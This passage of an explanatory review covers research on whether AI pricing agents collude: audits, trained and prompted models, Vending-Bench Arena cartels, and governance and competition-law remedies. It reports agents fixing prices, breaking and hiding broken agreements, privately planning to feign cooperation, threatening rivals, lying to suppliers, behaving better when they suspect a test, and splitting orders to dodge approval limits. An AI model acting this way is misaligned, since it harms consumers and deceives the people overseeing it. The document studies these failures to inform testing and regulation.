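- Placebos. Some agents had instructions to care only about the current period, so they had no reason to punish for the sake of future profit. They show what prices look like without a long-term strategy.
- A change of currency unit. Multiplying all costs and values by ten should multiply the prices of a strategic agent by ten as well. An agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost charges 1.50 in the original market, close to the competitive price. In the rescaled market it charges 10.50, when the competitive price is 14.73.
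- Positive controls. An audit that never finds punishment might simply be unable to detect it, so the researchers included agents that were sure to punish. When they instructed the small open model Qwen3-8B to punish cuts, its response was 1.72 per unit, and cheating lost money.

The Q-learning programs also appeared to punish price cuts. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival cut by 1.3 times as much, and the original cut was unprofitable. But these programs also cut their prices when a rival raised its own, so they were reacting to any departure from the usual pattern, not just to cheating.

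### The same price from two kinds of training

Tran and Yu then used reinforcement learning to train language models against different rivals. Their main model, Qwen3-0.6B, is very small by current standards. Before training, it charged far more than the monopoly price, earned little and did not respond to its rival. They then paired each trained version with a copy of itself and repeated the forced 10% price cut.

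| Rival during training | Price against its own copy | Profit relative to competition | Response per unit of cut | Did the cut pay? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A copy of itself | Cost plus 0.50 | 1.05 times | 0.00 | No |
| One that repeats the agent's last price | Twice cost | 1.50 times | 0.00 | Yes |
| One that often cheats | Twice cost | 1.49 times | 1.00 | No |

Agents trained against a rival that copied their prices learned that cutting prices doesn't pay, because the rival matched every cut. But the rival never cut first, so the agents had no practice responding to a cut. When two of these agents competed, each avoided undercutting the other, even though neither would have punished a cut.

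The cheating rival undercut the monopoly price in about half of the periods, then went back up. An agent that copied the low price one period later could therefore undercut the rival and win its customers. Two agents that copy price cuts in this way punish each other for cutting, although their training rewarded them only for exploiting a cheating rival. A company that trains its pricing agent against aggressive discounters could therefore produce one that helps enforce high prices when it competes with copies of itself.

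The table shows one training run for each rival, and the results against the cheat varied between runs. Only four of nine runs produced a pair that enforced its high price against a 10% cut, two of them narrowly. In two others, the copies undercut each other into a price war. Enforcement was also weak where it arose, since cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

A harsher response to cheating would have raised the agent's profit in training by about 5%. If the agent had answered with a price well below the competitive level, the rival would have stopped cheating for ten periods. No run learned to do this unaided, because an agent learns only from what it tries, and each of the nine runs tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs, but with thirty times as much experience.

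Tran and Yu also forced the price war into one in ten of the model's responses. All four runs then learned it, but three used it only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it.

### One prompted model in nine

Most shops would give an existing model instructions instead of training their own. Of the nine models that Tran and Yu tested this way in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. When a rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 lowered its own price by 1.01 for each unit of the rival's cut, compared with 0.37 for a seller maximising its current profit. Its notes contained rules such as "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)".

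Even so, prices settled at a cartel-like level in only two of eight sessions, and average profit wasn't clearly above the competitive level. The example of 1.81 comes from one of those two sessions. The researchers restarted that session with the same notes but changed one sentence of the goal, telling the model to care only about the current period. It then lowered its price by only 0.40 for each unit its rival cut, and so no longer punished the cut.

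The other models' high prices usually came from simple habits. Six open models ran under the researchers' own prompt, and one of them also ran with reasoning turned on. In six of these seven set-ups, the change of currency unit altered how competitive the prices looked, so the agents were probably anchoring on particular numbers rather than responding to the market. Some models mentioned price wars in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

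These results weaken part of the earlier evidence from GPT-4. Even when instructed to care only about the current period, the open model gpt-oss-20b showed a link of 0.21 between its price and its rival's previous price, twice the figure that Fish and colleagues had interpreted as a sign of punishment. Their experiment with implanted warnings still shows that fear of a price war discourages price cuts, but it doesn't show that either agent would have started a price war. Tran and Yu didn't test GPT-4, so we don't know whether its agents enforced their high prices.

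The audit could also miss some agents that punish price cuts. It forces a cut for only one period, so it would not detect an agent that retaliates only after a second cut. GPT-5.2 was the only closed commercial model in the pricing tests, and stronger models have appeared since. In a second game, agents traded an asset instead of setting prices. Only two of the 140 tests on agents without instructions to punish showed a significant response, no more than chance would produce.

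### Buyers pay the same either way

The two trained pairs that charged twice their cost had almost identical prices and profits, but only one pair would have punished an agent for cutting its price. This is the clearest reason not to infer collusion from prices.

A given price rise harms customers equally whether or not the agents talked to each other. Under the demand formula, 94 of every 100 potential customers buy something at the competitive price. At a price of 2.00, only 67 do, and they pay 36% more. Consumer surplus, the total value customers place on their purchases minus what they pay, falls by about 62%.

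The remedy depends on why the price is high. If neither agent would punish a price cut, one shop can break the high price by switching to an agent that tries discounts, and it will profit. If the rival's agent would match the discount, the shop has less reason to try. An agent that overcharges because it has misread the currency may need only a better prompt.

Researchers disagree about whether to call high prices collusion when no threat of punishment enforces them. Tran and Yu require enforcement, Fish and colleagues use a broader definition, and Bichler and colleagues avoid the word because of its legal meaning. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, describes pairs of pricing strategies that contain no explicit threats and still lead to near-monopoly prices, although neither seller could gain by changing its strategy alone. This casts doubt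 on the usual economic intuition that high prices without threats mean some seller is failing to maximise its profit. Banning agents that punish would therefore not guarantee competitive prices.

### What the agent can see

Bichler and colleagues asked which features of an agent's set-up lead to high prices. Their main market is the harshest for sellers because the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, and 1,000 buyers will pay up to 0.36. If two firms both charge 0.36, each makes a profit of 130, but a firm that undercuts the other by one price step of 0.013 makes 247.

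The study compared two ways of using the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. A "raw-history" agent read the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every period. A "summary" agent read only a summary of its own results. Every 25 periods, it returned a set of probabilities, and a program drew the prices from them.

Two raw-history agents kept prices high, and buyers received 15% of the total gains from trade. With two summary agents, prices fell close to cost, and buyers received 95%.

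To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in the market with slightly different products. Having the agent return probabilities instead of a price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the raw history with a summary, roughly halved the gap between the actual and competitive prices. Each variant had only five runs, and results varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

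But hiding prices doesn't always help. When a raw-history agent competed with one that used summaries but updated its prices every period, the raw-history agent held a high price and the other sold just below it. The market price averaged 0.36 when both agents could see rival prices, and 0.26 when the raw-history agent's prices were hidden from the other. The lower average was still far above cost because the other agent could infer from its own sales that high prices worked.

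In one run, the raw-history agent quickly led a simple program to higher prices. The program raised its price by one step after every sale and lowered it after a period without one. From the third period on, the agent charged the same price as the program. Ties split the customers, so the program always made a sale and raised its price, and the agent followed. Both reached the ceiling in period 21 and stayed there.

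Shops may also have a reason to adopt agents that don't raise prices. Over 2,000 periods, summary agents earned 71% to 72% of the two firms' combined profit when competing against each of four conventional learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting the algorithms before they had finished learning.

Tran and Yu's criticism partly applies to these results. Bichler and colleagues measured prices and profits but didn't force any price cuts, so they can't tell whether their high-price pairs would have punished cheating. They acknowledge this and call for tests that do force cuts. But their main finding, that the information an agent receives changes the prices buyers pay, doesn't depend on the answer.

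### Instructions that improve themselves

In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) tested the effect of having software rewrite the agents' instructions to raise profits. Two GPT-5.2 agents competed in four markets of 30 periods each. Another model then read their records and revised a shared set of advice, and the process repeated for three rounds.

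The advice increasingly focused on the gap between an agent's price and its rival's. Agents were advised to keep a steady discount, avoid ties, and raise their prices when competitors' prices drifted up. Prices became steadier, and each agent's profit moved closer to its share of the monopoly profit (p = 0.03), but total profit didn't change significantly. The agents had already been charging more than the competitive price, so rewriting the advice mainly made these high prices more stable and the profit split more even. The agents behaved similarly in four new markets.

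Tian calls this collusion based only on prices and profits, so Tran and Yu's criticism applies fully. An agent that keeps a fixed discount might follow its rival's price down as well as up, which could work as punishment. Only a forced price cut would show whether it does.

The agents were also less independent than two competing shops would be. One model read both sellers' private records and wrote a single set of advice for both agents. The advice was meant to raise aggregate profit. If that meant the sellers' combined profit, the monopoly price was the target from the start. The experiment is a better guide to a market where both shops use the same pricing service than to one where each shop improves its own agent.

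### What the simulated markets leave out

The number of sellers is fixed in all of these experiments. In a real market, two shops that charge £45 for a £33 spade give a third a reason to open. The newcomer has no shared history with the others and no customers to lose in a price war.

Most of the experiments also have only two sellers. Bichler and colleagues tried a few larger markets, with one run of 300 periods each. With three raw-history agents, prices cycled between high and low, while with four, prices stayed at the ceiling from period 74 onwards. Three-seller markets that mixed different kinds of agent ended close to the competitive price. In theory, high prices are harder to sustain with more sellers, but single runs can't confirm or refute that. In *Agent Bazaar*, where five sellers competed for customers who compared every price, most firms went bankrupt instead of forming anything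 like a cartel.

Demand in the pricing games follows a fixed formula, so an agent that can read its rival's price always knows whether the rival has cheated. In a real market, a shop may sell fewer spades because of rain rather than because a rival cut its price. In a small test of this problem, Tran and Yu told agents in their trading game to punish whenever total orders looked suspiciously large, without showing them who had ordered what. The agents often punished in response to random fluctuations and didn't respond significantly to real cheating.

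Real buyers can also bargain. A landscaping firm that wants 180 spades can ask the garden shop for a private discount, which the rival's agent won't see online. Secret discounts are a classic way for cartels to break down, because a seller can undercut the cartel price without the others noticing.

Buyers' own agents won't necessarily restore competition. *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 study in which online platforms and sellers separately learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. Consumers ended up worse off even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

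## Do agents form cartels when they can communicate?

Agents for two competing shops may have innocent reasons to email each other. If a courier delivers one shop's spades to the other by mistake, the quickest way to get them back is for one agent to email the other. But the agents can also use email to agree on the price of spades.

### Price floors by the third round

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which groups of three to eight agents played a Bertrand game, where sellers of the same product compete on price. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit.

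When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round. One pointed out that they all paid 10 per unit, argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to divide the market into niches. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices that none would undercut. Equal costs probably made this easier. If one seller had paid 8 and the others 12, it could have taken the whole market at 11.99 and would have wanted something in return for not undercutting them.

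Anthropic then removed every direct channel. The agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. But strong competition can produce identical prices too, so matching prices suggest a cartel only if they are high, such as 18 rather than 10.01. Anthropic's article doesn't give the prices, so the experiment is much better evidence of explicit agreements than of tacit ones. Reading the agents' messages may not reveal every agreement, since agents could in principle hide signals in ordinary-looking text. The article also doesn't report whether eight agents found it harder to collude than three.

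Similar behaviour appeared in the simulated auction in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, where every model tested used a messaging channel to negotiate price floors, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. Some agents also took turns at the profitable trades, so each got a share without bidding against the others.

### Competing vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' vending-machine test, is closer to running a business than a pricing game is, because agents in a pricing game choose little besides the price. In Arena, several agents each manage a machine at the same location for a simulated year. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored separately on its final bank balance.

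According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, agents in the July round knew that their rivals were also AI agents, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. An agent could report a rival to management. Every report got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and management never intervened, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

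### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

The first widely reported cartel of 2026 came in February. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 celebrated the higher price of water by saying "My pricing coordination worked!" Opus 4.6 also sent its rivals to expensive suppliers.

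In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than earlier models. Andon Labs also found none of the lying or attempts to control competitors seen in those models. In one game, Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, noted that the rules didn't forbid price coordination, and accepted a pricing agreement. It raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly".

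Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model, Claude Fable 5, a partial step back. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In one game, Fable 5 first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered it again as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

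In another of Andon Labs' business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Email volume doesn't explain the whole difference, because coordination came up in Fable 5's emails at more than twice the rate it did in Opus 4.8's.

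An agent can also refuse to join a cartel and still aim for the same result. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* describes a case in which Fable 5 refused an invitation in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so anyone who checked only its messages would have seen nothing wrong.

### The July round

In July, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), and TechFeed's longer one give this sequence of events:

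1. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. All three agents were buying them at $1.50, and Sol promised that everyone would sell out within a couple of days at a profit.
2. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.
3. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation, but didn't report it, and cut its own prices too.
4. Sol asked management to penalise Opus 5.
5. Opus 5 proposed that each machine sell different products.
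6. Opus 5 refused a new price floor because it might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels.
7. Opus 5 offered a truce, while its private reasoning contained a plan to appear cooperative and keep undercutting the others on the most profitable products.

The Sherman Act also covers agreements to divide a market, so Opus 5's own proposal in step 5 had the same legal problem as the price floor it refused.

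Over the whole round, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. After breaking an agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 didn't tell it for a week. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

TechRepublic and Vending Times both reported $11,182 as Opus 5's balance in the competition, and Vending Times called it the highest. On Andon Labs' own leaderboard, that figure is Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone. The mistake makes the model that broke the most agreements look like the winner, when it came second.

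### A round without cartels

In September, three newer models played four games, and none of them colluded. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a split of six games out of six for one and none out of four for the other would occur by chance once in 210 times. However, the two models faced different opponents, which may explain some of the change.

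Four games are too few to show that Opus 5.5 never colludes. A model that colluded in half its games would still have a 6% chance of not colluding in any of four. All three September models also lied to suppliers, and Grok 4.7 lied to its rivals too.

The rounds also give some idea of whether collusion pays:

| Round | Models, highest balance first | Price agreements |
| :- | :- | :- |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ahead of Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 joined some |
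| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 ahead of Fable 5 | Fable 5 proposed them all, GPT-5.5 refused |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol ($7,400), Opus 5 ($7,000), Kimi K3 ($3,200) | All three agents broke at least one |
| September | GPT-6 Sol ($10,530), Opus 5.5 ($8,094), Grok 4.7 ($7,930) | None |

The three agents in September made about $26,600 in total, compared with $17,600 for the three in July. Different models took part, so this doesn't prove the July agreements were unprofitable, but an agreement that breaks down in a day can't raise profits for long. GPT-5.5 did well in June while refusing every offer. It had also beaten Opus 4.7 in April with "clean tactics", according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relays a post by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman.

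### Why break an agreement after a minute?

Sol's one-cent cut makes sense if most customers buy from the cheapest machine, as they do in the Arena. Suppose the three machines together sell 90 drinks a day. At the agreed price of $2.15, each machine sells 30 and makes a profit of $30 \times 0.65 = \$19.50$. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $90 \times 0.64 = \$57.60$, which is $38.10 more.

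Suppose the others respond with a price war at $1.60, in which each machine makes $3.00 a day. Sol then loses $16.50 a day compared with the agreement, so a three-day war wipes out its gain. If the others take a week to notice the cut, Sol has gained $266.70, and the war has to last 17 days to wipe that out. This is why Opus 5 benefited from its week of silence towards Kimi K3.

The calculation also shows that Sol's sales pitch was odd. If all three machines would have sold out at $2.15, undercutting the others would mainly have emptied Sol's machine sooner.

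Two features of the contest make cheating more attractive than it would be for a real shop. According to TechRepublic, the agents' mission was to make more money than the other models. A cartel that gives every agent an extra $1,000 leaves the ranking unchanged, so an agent trying to win gains most by persuading the others to keep their prices high and then undercutting them. The year also has a known last day, whereas the garden shop and its rival expect to be in business next year. As the last day approaches, the other agents have less time to retaliate, and an agent that cheats on the last day faces no retaliation.

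### Were the cartels enforced?

Some agents tried to hold the others to their promises. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they stopped charging the agreed price. It told one rival that it and a third agent had "far deeper reserves" and that the rival would run out of money first. Such a threat can deter cheating, but only if the agent making it is willing to lose money to carry it out.

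In July, Opus 5 lowered its prices after Sol broke the agreement. Opus 5 could have been punishing Sol or just reacting to the loss of customers. Only a forced price cut, like the one in Tran and Yu's audit, would distinguish the two.

Sol's appeal to management was another attempt at enforcement, even though Sol had broken the agreement first. It asked an outside authority to punish a rival for lowering prices, which real cartels normally can't do because they would have to admit to the cartel.

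Controlling rivals' supplies could be a stronger way to enforce price agreements. Opus 5 started a wholesale business without being asked and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A rival that accepted and then undercut Opus 5 could lose its discounted stock, so Opus 5 could punish it without lowering its own prices. Fable 5 similarly planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock.

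### Does the prompt cause the cartels?

One objection is that the agents are doing what they were asked. In the prompt it publishes for the single-player version, Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance and doesn't mention the law. A human manager with the same instructions would know that forming a cartel can lead to prison.

The prompt can't be the whole explanation, though, because models given the same goal behaved differently. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel in the games where Fable 5 proposed them. But this comparison doesn't show how much the instructions matter, because it varies the model, not the prompt.

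Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models secret tools for colluding in two games, one about bluffing and one about managing a shared resource. They described the tools in six ways. Even when told outright that the tools were unfair and harmful to others, ten of the twelve models accepted both at least 98% of the time, and the models often acknowledged the unfairness when explaining their choice. So telling an agent that something is wrong may have little effect if nothing forbids it.

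A direct prohibition may work better. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of how AI managers treat other AI agents, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested. Neither experiment involved prices, so we can only guess how adding "do not agree prices with competitors" to a pricing agent's prompt would affect its behaviour. This would be easy to test in the Arena.

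The chance of punishment also seems to matter. Opus 4.8 turned down one cartel as "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs concluded that it generally refused because it feared the consequences. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons for refusing. Opus 5 treated refunds similarly, reasoning in one game that ignoring customers' emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. It paid $8.54 in refunds over six games, while Sol paid $655 and still won.

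An agent that obeys only because it fears punishment may behave well under a regulator but badly when reports get only an automatic reply. Andon Labs suspects that something like this applies to Fable 5, which lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Fraud is easier to detect than a quiet agreement on prices, so the model may have been avoiding what it was likely to be caught doing rather than what does the most harm. Andon Labs calls this reading speculative. One could test it by comparing how many cartels form in the same game when management investigates reports and when it sends only the automatic reply.

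### Do the agents think it's a game?

The agents often recognised the Arena as a simulation, so their behaviour there may reveal little about how they would act in a real market, just as robbing a bank in a video game reveals little about a person's character. Fable 5 considered withholding a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, replied to this objection in July. According to TechFeed, he argued that people can reliably tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that models can. A model that mistook a real shop for a test could collude with real competitors.

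Suspecting a test can also make an agent behave better. Opus 4.8 wondered what punishments Andon Labs might have programmed into the game. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the effect more directly by giving Claude models a coding task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

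If pricing agents react in the same way, simulations, including the September round, could exaggerate collusion by models that treat the customers as fictional and understate it in models that behave better under observation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audits, in which Opus 5.5 treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a real choice, in 36% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. That difference is far too small to explain why Opus 5 colluded in every game and Opus 5.5 in none. But cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic did little to estimate how such suspicions change a model's behaviour, and without that estimate it is hard to know how many of Opus 5.5's thirty refusals would have happened in a real shop.

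## Who can prevent these failures when agents have different owners?

The garden shop's owner can rewrite the instructions of the shop's own pricing agent, but not those of the rival's. A marketplace where both shops sell could set rules for both agents. Reid and colleagues use this difference in reach to sort systems of agents into three levels:

- Singular governance: one organisation controls every agent.
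- Federated governance: several organisations follow shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a marketplace.
- Open environments: agents meet on the internet, and nobody governs them all.

The level depends on where an owner uses an agent, not on how capable the agent is. It can change without the owner noticing. For example, if a customer's shopping agent starts writing to the shop's agent, the shop no longer controls every agent in the conversation.

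### One runaway order at three levels

Suppose the shop's buyer needs 100 plant covers a week, but the agent that handles its requests releases only 50. The buyer infers that it gets half of what it asks for, so it orders 200. It still gets 50, so it doubles its order again to 400. After ten doublings it is asking for 102,400 covers. If stock arrives and the other agent fills the whole order, the shop owes about £1.2 million at £12 a cover.

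If the other agent is the shop's own stock controller, the owner can read both agents' records, cap the orders or switch both off. The cap has to apply to the total, because an agent can get around a limit on each order by splitting its purchases. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier study from the same institute, gives the invented example of a retailer whose finance chief must approve any order above $10,000 and whose inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

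If the other agent belongs to a supplier on a wholesale marketplace, the shop can still cap its own buyer's orders. But when stock is short, a shop that limits its orders while others inflate theirs gets a smaller share, so the limit has to apply to everyone. Only the marketplace can limit every member to, say, twice its usual order, or hold unusual orders until a person confirms them.

On the open internet, the shop may not know who runs the other agent, and nobody can pause both agents. The shop can only limit its own losses, with a spending cap and a short list of approved sellers. Reid and colleagues advise owners to treat every unknown agent as untrustworthy, however cooperative it seems at first.

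### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Each agent in this example could pass a test on its own, because the orders escalate only when the two agents interact. With a simulated supplier that fills half of every order, the buyer would order 200, receive 100 and stop. The other agent correctly keeps to its limit of 50.

Safety experiments support the same conclusion. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found that models trained to avoid harm caused it more often in multi-agent frameworks than on their own. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) concludes that a group's safety depends on its weakest member.

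A test of the whole system therefore needs all the agents, with the models, instructions and tools they will have in actual use. It also needs their message channels, their safeguards and an environment that responds to their actions. Testers can then delay a message, corrupt a result, add a malfunctioning agent or enlarge the group, and see whether the trouble spreads. They should also reword the instructions without changing the meaning, because small differences can change how a group behaves. *Risk Analysis Techniques* recommends starting with simple simulations, then moving to a realistic but isolated copy, then to a small supervised trial, and only then to full use with monitoring.

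When agents have different owners, no single owner can assemble the whole system to test it. A marketplace can require its members to bring their agents to a joint test. Without a joint test, a shop has to build stand-ins for its suppliers' agents, and its results are only as reliable as its guesses about how those agents behave.

Even a well-run test can mislead if it measures the wrong thing, such as how many messages express agreement instead of whether the work got done. It may also miss rare failures. For example, a test of 300 runs has a 74% chance of missing a failure that occurs in one run in 1,000.

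The 2025 study suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. For example, a rate of 2% and a factor of 5 give a working estimate of 10%. If a failure never appeared in the simulation, this method estimates its rate as zero, whatever the factor. A more cautious tester would start from the highest rate that the runs can't rule out. After 300 runs without a failure, that rate is about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, and multiplying it by 5 gives 5%.

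Scale is another difficulty. Lee and colleagues argue that no existing simulation combines separate goals, shared rules, real autonomy and a large population. They warn that a rule for taking turns may work with a few agents but fail when many learn to flood the channel. The market also changes once the agents enter it, so a booking agent tested against five rivals may face fifty six months later.

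### Identity and records

Most of the proposed controls depend on knowing who owns each agent. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, according to Reid and colleagues. That is an average of almost 90 agents per person, so a limit of one vote or one order per agent would have achieved little there.

The technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues them to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. Withdrawing a credential is also hard without a central issuer. Current systems instead use credentials that expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months. Payment networks are further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January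 2026, lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase.

A record of who authorised what has to cover both sides of a deal. Each company can sign the record of its own agents' actions, and a shared log can make later changes detectable. The signature shows that the company endorsed the record but doesn't prove the record is true.

The timing of the check matters too. Suppose the owner lets the buyer spend up to £20,000, then corrects the limit to £10,000 while the buyer is still negotiating. A buyer that checked its authority only at the start could sign for £18,000. Checking again just before signing would prevent this, and a cooling-off period would give the owner a chance to cancel the deal.

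### Reputation

A reputation score lets the shop deal with a supplier it has never met, but one owner with 90 agents can have 89 of them praise the other one. Tying each agent to a verified owner would let the system count those 89 reviews as one. Honest reviews may also be skewed, because language models give praise too much weight when they summarise other agents' experiences. Reid and colleagues know of no working reputation system that solves both problems.

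Reputation also fails against an agent that behaves well until the stakes are high. A supplier could deliver fifty small orders on time and then vanish with the payment for a large one. So even when a good record justifies trading with an agent, it is weak grounds for paying that agent a large sum in advance.

### What enforced rules achieved in a simulated market

The best experimental evidence on market rules comes from *Institutional AI*, which compared a written ban on collusion with penalties. Two agents each ran a firm that sold the same two products. Every round, each agent chose how much of each product to make, and the price fell as total output rose. The agents couldn't exchange messages.

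The experiment follows an earlier one in which each firm could make one product for 40 and the other for 50, and the price of a product was

$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

where $Q$ is the two firms' combined output of it. With these numbers, competing firms each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other. The price is 63 and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it can restrict output to 60 units, charge 70 and earn 1,800. Dividing the market therefore raises each firm's profit by 356, and buyers pay for it.

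The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, each agent's instructions banned collusion and market division. In the third, an ordinary program looked for signs of coordination, such as each firm specialising in one product. It responded with a warning, then with fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally with a temporary suspension. Firms that resumed competing could earn credits against their penalties.

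The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe):

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had almost no effect, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini scored higher with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). A plain instruction had reduced coercion in the benchmark of AI managers, so a prohibition may work for some kinds of misconduct but fail when agents gain by breaking it. The enforced rules lowered the score in all six pairings of models, three of which mixed models from different companies.

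A simple condition explains when a penalty should deter. If $p$ is the chance of detection, $S$ the penalty and $\Delta\pi$ the extra profit from collusion, honesty pays when

$$pS \geq \Delta\pi$$

With the numbers above, the smallest fine is 35% of 1,800, or 630. It deters collusion if the program detects at least 57% of collusive rounds ($356/630$). If the fine is the whole profit, detecting 20% of them is enough.

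The fall in collusion is large, but the collusion score uses the same measures of specialisation and concentration that the program punished, so the agents might have learned to keep those measures low while still restricting output. Profits fell by 16%, which suggests more competition, but the fines account for part of that drop. The firms under enforced rules also received a notice about their status every round. Repeating the experiment with notices but no fines would show how much of the effect came from the notices alone.

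The program also intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. A real marketplace with thousands of sellers could run such a system only if it raised very few false alarms. The marketplace also might not want to run one, because a 10% commission earns it £4.50 on a spade sold at the cartel price of £45 and £3.30 on one sold at £33.

### Deposits, spending limits, halts and disputes

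A fine deters only if someone can collect it, and an agent with no traceable owner can disappear. A deposit solves this because the marketplace already holds the money. In the earlier example, two shops each gained £600 a week by keeping spades at £45. If the marketplace has a 5% chance of detecting this in any week, each shop must stand to lose at least $600/0.05 = £12{,}000$. A large chain could easily deposit that much, but a small shop might have to stay out of the market. The fines in the simulated market are only indirect evidence for deposits, since no firm there had to pay anything in advance.

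An owner can set spending limits without anyone else's cooperation, which makes them the most useful control on the open internet, provided they cover all the owner's agents combined.

A market-wide halt can break a loop that no participant can stop alone, as the five-second pause did in the flash crash of 2010. A marketplace's operator can halt trading there, but if the same agents trade on ten marketplaces, a halt on one may just move the rush to the other nine. Reid and colleagues found no body that coordinates halts across platforms, and it is unclear whether an operator would be legally protected if it stopped everyone's trade. They also recommend keeping the triggers secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. *Institutional AI* instead published its rules so that firms could predict the penalties. A marketplace could publish the penalties but hide the exact thresholds.

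Some disputes arise because two agents use the same word differently. The supplier's agent may count an order as "delivered" when it reaches the depot, while the shop's agent counts it only when it reaches the shop's door. A shared list of definitions prevents many such disputes. For other disputes, the marketplace's contract can name an arbitrator, specify which records count as evidence and set a cancellation period. These measures work at human speed, so they can settle who pays for the 102,400 covers but are unlikely to stop the order.

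### Why competition law depends on agreement

Whether two shops that both charge £45 are breaking the law depends on how they arrived at the price. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. Neither forbids a shop from responding to a rival's price. Competition also produces matching prices, and a court can more easily order firms to stop making deals than to ignore each other's prices.

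Shared pricing software sits between the two cases, because competitors can coordinate through it without speaking to one another. In July 2026, a US appeals court revived a lawsuit over hotels in Atlantic City. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a law firm's review, the complaint alleged that:

- the hotels gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to a common platform;
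- each knew that its competitors did the same;
- they followed the platform's recommendations at a very high rate.

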